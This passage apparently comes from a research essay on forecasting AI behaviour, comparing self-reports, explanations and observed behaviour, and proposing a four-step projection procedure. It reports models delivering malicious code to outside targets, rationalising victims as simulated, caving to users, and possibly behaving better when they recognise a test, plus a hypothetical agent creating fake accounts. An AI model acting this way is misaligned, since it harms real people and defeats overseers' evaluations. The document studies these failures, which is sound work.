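Reading a model's reasoning while it works is another way to find out what it thinks. In the replays, models that attacked considered the possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same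 file, so by Bayes's rule the file should not have changed the probability that the maintainer was an AI. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

### How well a model's answers predict its behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested self-reports on a wider range of behaviour. They used 12 versions of models from six companies and nine sets of tests, on behaviour such as lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. One set measures, for each school subject, how often a model gives in when a user disputes its correct answer. The table shows how closely different kinds of prediction correlated with a model's actual behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

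| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model's answer about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |
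| Model's own behaviour in newly written, similar scenarios | 0.14 |

The models' predictions seemed to reflect some information about how AI assistants behave but very little about how each model differs from the rest. The models also gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

As with the speed date, the best guide was how others had behaved in the same situation. But this works less well where models differ most. On one of the two tests of whether agents follow a set policy, other models' behaviour didn't help at all (−0.09). It would probably also be a poor guide to an AGI that differed from earlier systems in some important way.

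A model's explanations may be more useful when they concern a decision it has just made. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected their answers and explanations. Other AI models then predicted how each would answer a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

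**gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)**

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across the models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation was also more useful than one a different model wrote for the same answer.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving and killing four women. It let the car continue and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

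*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit when two models explained unusual behaviour and mistakes in open-ended conversations. Both results may be right, since a short form with a few features is much easier to explain than a strange remark. Together with Blandfort and Pawar's results, they suggest that a forecaster will usually learn more by asking a model why it made a particular choice than by asking what it would do in a new situation.

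### Watching what it does

Watching what a system does avoids relying on imagination or self-report, but the results may apply only to the situations tested. A model with a 1% chance of misbehaving on each run of a test would still behave well in all 300 runs about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so if a model passes all 300, a rate much above 1% is unlikely. This holds only if the runs are a fair sample of the situations that matter and the model behaves the same way when it recognizes a test.

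Järviniemi and colleagues found reasons to doubt the second condition. They put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Of two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But the later models also considered much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the later models were safer or only better at recognising a test.

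Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated in its reasoning that the results were fabricated. It might have been more careful with a project it believed was real. The attacks still matter because Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated in July, when they were real.

The first condition, a fair sample, is just as hard to meet. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly malicious, like those trained on insecure code. Such models may pass standard tests after developers mix in good data or add further training on good behaviour, but the bad behaviour returned when a prompt resembled the original data. Blandfort and Pawar's correlation of 0.14 also suggests that a fair sample is hard to get, since even a model's behaviour in similar scenarios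 was usually a poor guide to its behaviour in the original ones. The correlation was higher (0.56) in their tests of serious misconduct by AI agents, so watching a model may be more informative about some kinds of behaviour than others.

### How well researchers predict AI behaviour

AI researchers might project less than the public does because they know more about these systems. Owain Evans, who worked on the insecure-code experiment, told 80,000 Hours that his team informally tested whether people could predict its outcome. They described the experiment to a small group of survey respondents, who didn't expect what happened. This is weak evidence of how well researchers usually predict such results, because people tend to run these surveys only after a result has surprised them.

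Specialists in language models have also done badly at a related task, predicting which of two research ideas would work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a majority vote of five specialists was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, slightly worse than chance. Taking only the best specialist on each topic gave 60%, but that figure is too generous because the researchers chose those specialists by their scores on the same questions. The predictions were about research methods rather than how a model would treat people, so the errors need not come from projection.

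People seem to predict better when they can extend a trend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts of test scores with the results. The median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, but the median forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low. In one case, forecasts of how much AI would help people were much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a median forecast of 27% for novices using AI in a biology laboratory, while the actual figure was 5%. People with strong forecasting records did better than experts in biosecurity and virology.

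The most detailed test of predictions about misbehaviour used AI forecasters. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they could predict if training a model on particular data would make it more prone to a failure such as deception or flattery. A forecaster's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the failure increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading models that gave a direct answer scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that predicted the effects of their own training did worse than chance.

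A more structured method, which scored 0.80, had one AI rate how strongly and how broadly the training data encouraged misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined these ratings with how common the failure was in other models and how often the target model already showed it. The researchers measured failures with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match its behaviour in real use. Still, the result suggests that a forecaster can do better by answering several smaller questions than by relying on an overall impression.

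### A procedure for a forecaster

A forecaster could apply the same idea to projection in four steps:

1. Write down what you would do in the system's place, and how likely you would be to do it.
2. List the human drives that your answer relies on, such as sympathy, boredom, embarrassment or fear of punishment.
3. For each drive, ask whether the system has it, or has something else that would lead to the same action.
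4. Compare the forecast with what the system does, preferably in the middle of a real task and in situations where losing that drive would change its behaviour.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to get a correction accepted by an outside software project before Friday, and the project's volunteer maintainer doesn't reply. A forecaster thinks that they would send a polite reminder and wait, and puts the chance of this at 95%. That answer relies mainly on sympathy for the volunteer and on embarrassment at pestering a stranger. The forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the agent has something that works like these drives. Without it, they give the agent a 50% chance of waiting anyway, perhaps because it has learned to follow the project's rules. The forecast becomes:

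**0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68**

The chance that the agent does something else has risen from 5% to 32%. The forecaster now has a reason to consider what else it might do, and may think of fake accounts for the first time. To check, they should run the agent many times with a maintainer who doesn't answer, not just ask it whether fake accounts are wrong.

The third step is the hardest. The numbers in the example are guesses, and a forecaster who wants to trust the agent can easily guess higher. The list in the second step begins with human drives, so it won't reveal a motive that people don't have, such as wanting a high score from a grader for its own sake. The first step might do harm. In one of Eyal and colleagues' experiments, people who were told to consult their own feelings became less accurate. Writing down an answer could also make it harder to revise.

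The procedure itself is untested. To test it, researchers could randomly split forecasters into two groups and ask both to predict how a new model will behave, with only one group using the four steps. They could then compare each group's predictions with what the model does.
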